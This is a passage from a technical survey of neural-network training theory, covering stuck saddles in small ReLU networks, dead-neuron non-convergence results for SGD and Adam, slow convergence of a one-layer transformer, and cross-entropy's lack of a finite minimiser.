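At these saddles both neurons are active on the same half of the inputs. The network is exactly right on that half and outputs zero on the other, so the loss is $\frac14\|a\|^2$. In one of their runs, gradient descent started with both neurons near $1.5a$ and converged to such a saddle.

Small starting weights avoid the problem. Tinaz and colleagues prove that if the two output weights have opposite signs and the number of examples is at least a constant times the input dimension $d$, gradient descent on both layers converges to a global minimum, with a failure probability exponentially small in $d$. The hidden weights first turn towards $a$ and $-a$, then both layers grow, and finally the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem concerns the path gradient descent takes, because the landscape alone would allow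 training to stall.

With two neurons and random output signs, the signs agree half the time, and in experiments only those runs got stuck. With ten neurons, all the signs agree with probability $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%. Larger networks usually reached a global minimum in experiments, but the proof covers only two neurons.

### When Adam and stochastic gradient descent miss the minimum

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) prove in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* that training deep ReLU networks almost always misses the lowest achievable loss, which looks like the opposite of the wide-network theorems. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, Adam and several related optimisers, with arbitrary step sizes. In a sequence of growing networks, the probability that the loss stays above its lowest achievable value at every step goes to 1 as the number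 of weights goes to infinity. The probability of reaching that value shrinks at least exponentially with the width of the first hidden layer and with depth.

The proof relies on dead neurons. If the inputs lie in a cube and a first-layer neuron is off on the whole cube, its gradient is zero in every batch, so its weights never change. This also holds for Adam, because it rescales a running average of past gradients, and that average stays at zero.

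For one input between 0 and 1 and standard Gaussian weights and biases, a neuron starts dead with probability 37.5%. A layer of 20 such neurons has at least three dead ones with probability 99.3%.

Do and colleagues prove that if the lowest achievable loss is positive, networks with at least three dead neurons in the first layer cannot get arbitrarily close to it. With one hidden layer, for example, the combination $\sigma(z+h)-2\sigma(z)+\sigma(z-h)$ of three neurons is a narrow tent around $z=0$. If an example still has an error, the three dead neurons could instead form a tent that changes the prediction on that example alone and so lower the loss.

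Depth causes a different failure when the layers stay narrow. If all the weights and biases into a hidden layer are negative, the layer outputs zero for any input from the ReLU layer below. The network's output is then the same for every input, and training can change only the layers above that layer. With two neurons per layer, this happens in each layer with probability at least $1/64$, so a 500-layer network avoids it in fewer than one in a thousand random initialisations.

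These results are compatible with the wide-network proofs because they assume that, with probability approaching 1 as the networks grow, the lowest achievable loss is positive. A wide enough network can reach zero loss on distinct inputs, so the assumption fails when the data set is fixed and the width grows. It can hold only if the data set keeps outgrowing the network. Dead neurons do no harm in an over-parameterised network as long as the live ones can fit the labels.

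The theorem concerns the limit of large networks, so it may apply only to enormous ones. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a neuron with Gaussian weights is off on the entire cube of possible inputs with probability below $10^{-800}$. The proof counts only neurons that are off on the entire cube, though a neuron may well be off on every training image without meeting that condition.

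The theorem also gives no lower bound on how much the loss could still improve. A tent that corrects one example out of a million may change the average loss by very little. Do and colleagues stress that training can still reach a loss close to the best one, and that a theory of under-parameterised ReLU training should aim to prove this. They also cite a proof that Adam does not converge to any point if its step size stays above a fixed positive number, though in practice step sizes usually shrink towards the end of training.

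### Losses with no finite minimiser

A loss can also approach its lowest value without reaching it. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example with squared loss. A one-layer transformer learns from a teacher that, for each of $D$ output positions, averages $K$ of the $D$ input tokens and applies a fixed matrix. The inputs are Gaussian, the loss is averaged over their distribution, and attention depends only on token positions.

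Training starts from zero weights, and by symmetry three numbers describe the weights throughout. One scales the matrix, and the other two set the gap $a$ between the attention scores of the right and wrong tokens. Softmax attention gives each wrong token a weight of order $e^{-a}$, so matching the teacher exactly would require an infinite gap. The excess loss is of order $e^{-2a}$. Under gradient flow, $a$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-2a}$, so $e^{2a}$ grows linearly in time and the excess loss falls like $1/t$.

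Zhang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order $KD^4/(\eta T)$ after $T$ steps, so exponential convergence is impossible in this setting. At a fixed step size, increasing $D$ from 20 to 1,000 positions multiplies both bounds by more than six million. In their experiments, the excess loss follows a straight line of slope $-1$ on a log-log plot.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language modelling, has no global minimum at finite weights if the network can classify every training example correctly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. For two classes with labels $\pm1$ it equals $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where the margin $z=yf(x)$ is positive when the network is right. This is positive at every finite margin, but once the network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its output weights always lowers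 the loss towards zero.

For logistic loss on one example with a single weight $w$ and margin $w$, gradient flow from $w=0$ satisfies $w+e^w=t+1$. The weight reaches about 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time one million, with losses of about $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$. When the loss is small, the squared gradient is close to the square of the loss, so no PL inequality holds for all $w$.

The tangent kernel still gives a rate. Suppose that its smallest eigenvalue stays at least $\lambda$, and that the loss on each of the $n$ examples has fallen below 1. The derivative of each example's loss with respect to the output is then at least 0.63 times that loss in size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total loss $L$ falls at a rate of at least $0.4\lambda L^2/n$, which gives

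$$L(t)\le\frac{2.5\,n}{\lambda t}$$

with time measured from that moment. The difficulty is that the weights must travel infinitely far, while the proofs for wide networks control the kernel only in a ball around the start. Such an argument can show that training reaches a given small loss, with a larger ball for a smaller loss, but it cannot follow training forever. The theorem by Wang does not carry over directly either, because it measures the weights' distance from a stationary point, and the one-weight example has none.

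Weight decay restores a finite minimum. Adding $0.005w^2$ to the loss in the one-weight example puts the minimum at about $w=3.4$, where the cross-entropy term is still 0.034.

Without weight decay, the curvature in the one-weight example falls together with the loss, so any fixed step size eventually becomes small enough for the descent lemma. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues used this in 2024 to analyse linear classifiers on data that a hyperplane can separate. They proved that the initial oscillations of gradient descent end after a number of steps proportional to the step size. Over $T$ steps, a step size of order $T$ then gives a final loss of order $1/T^2$ up to logarithms, while a constant step size gives only order $1/T$, by the $1/t$ rate above.
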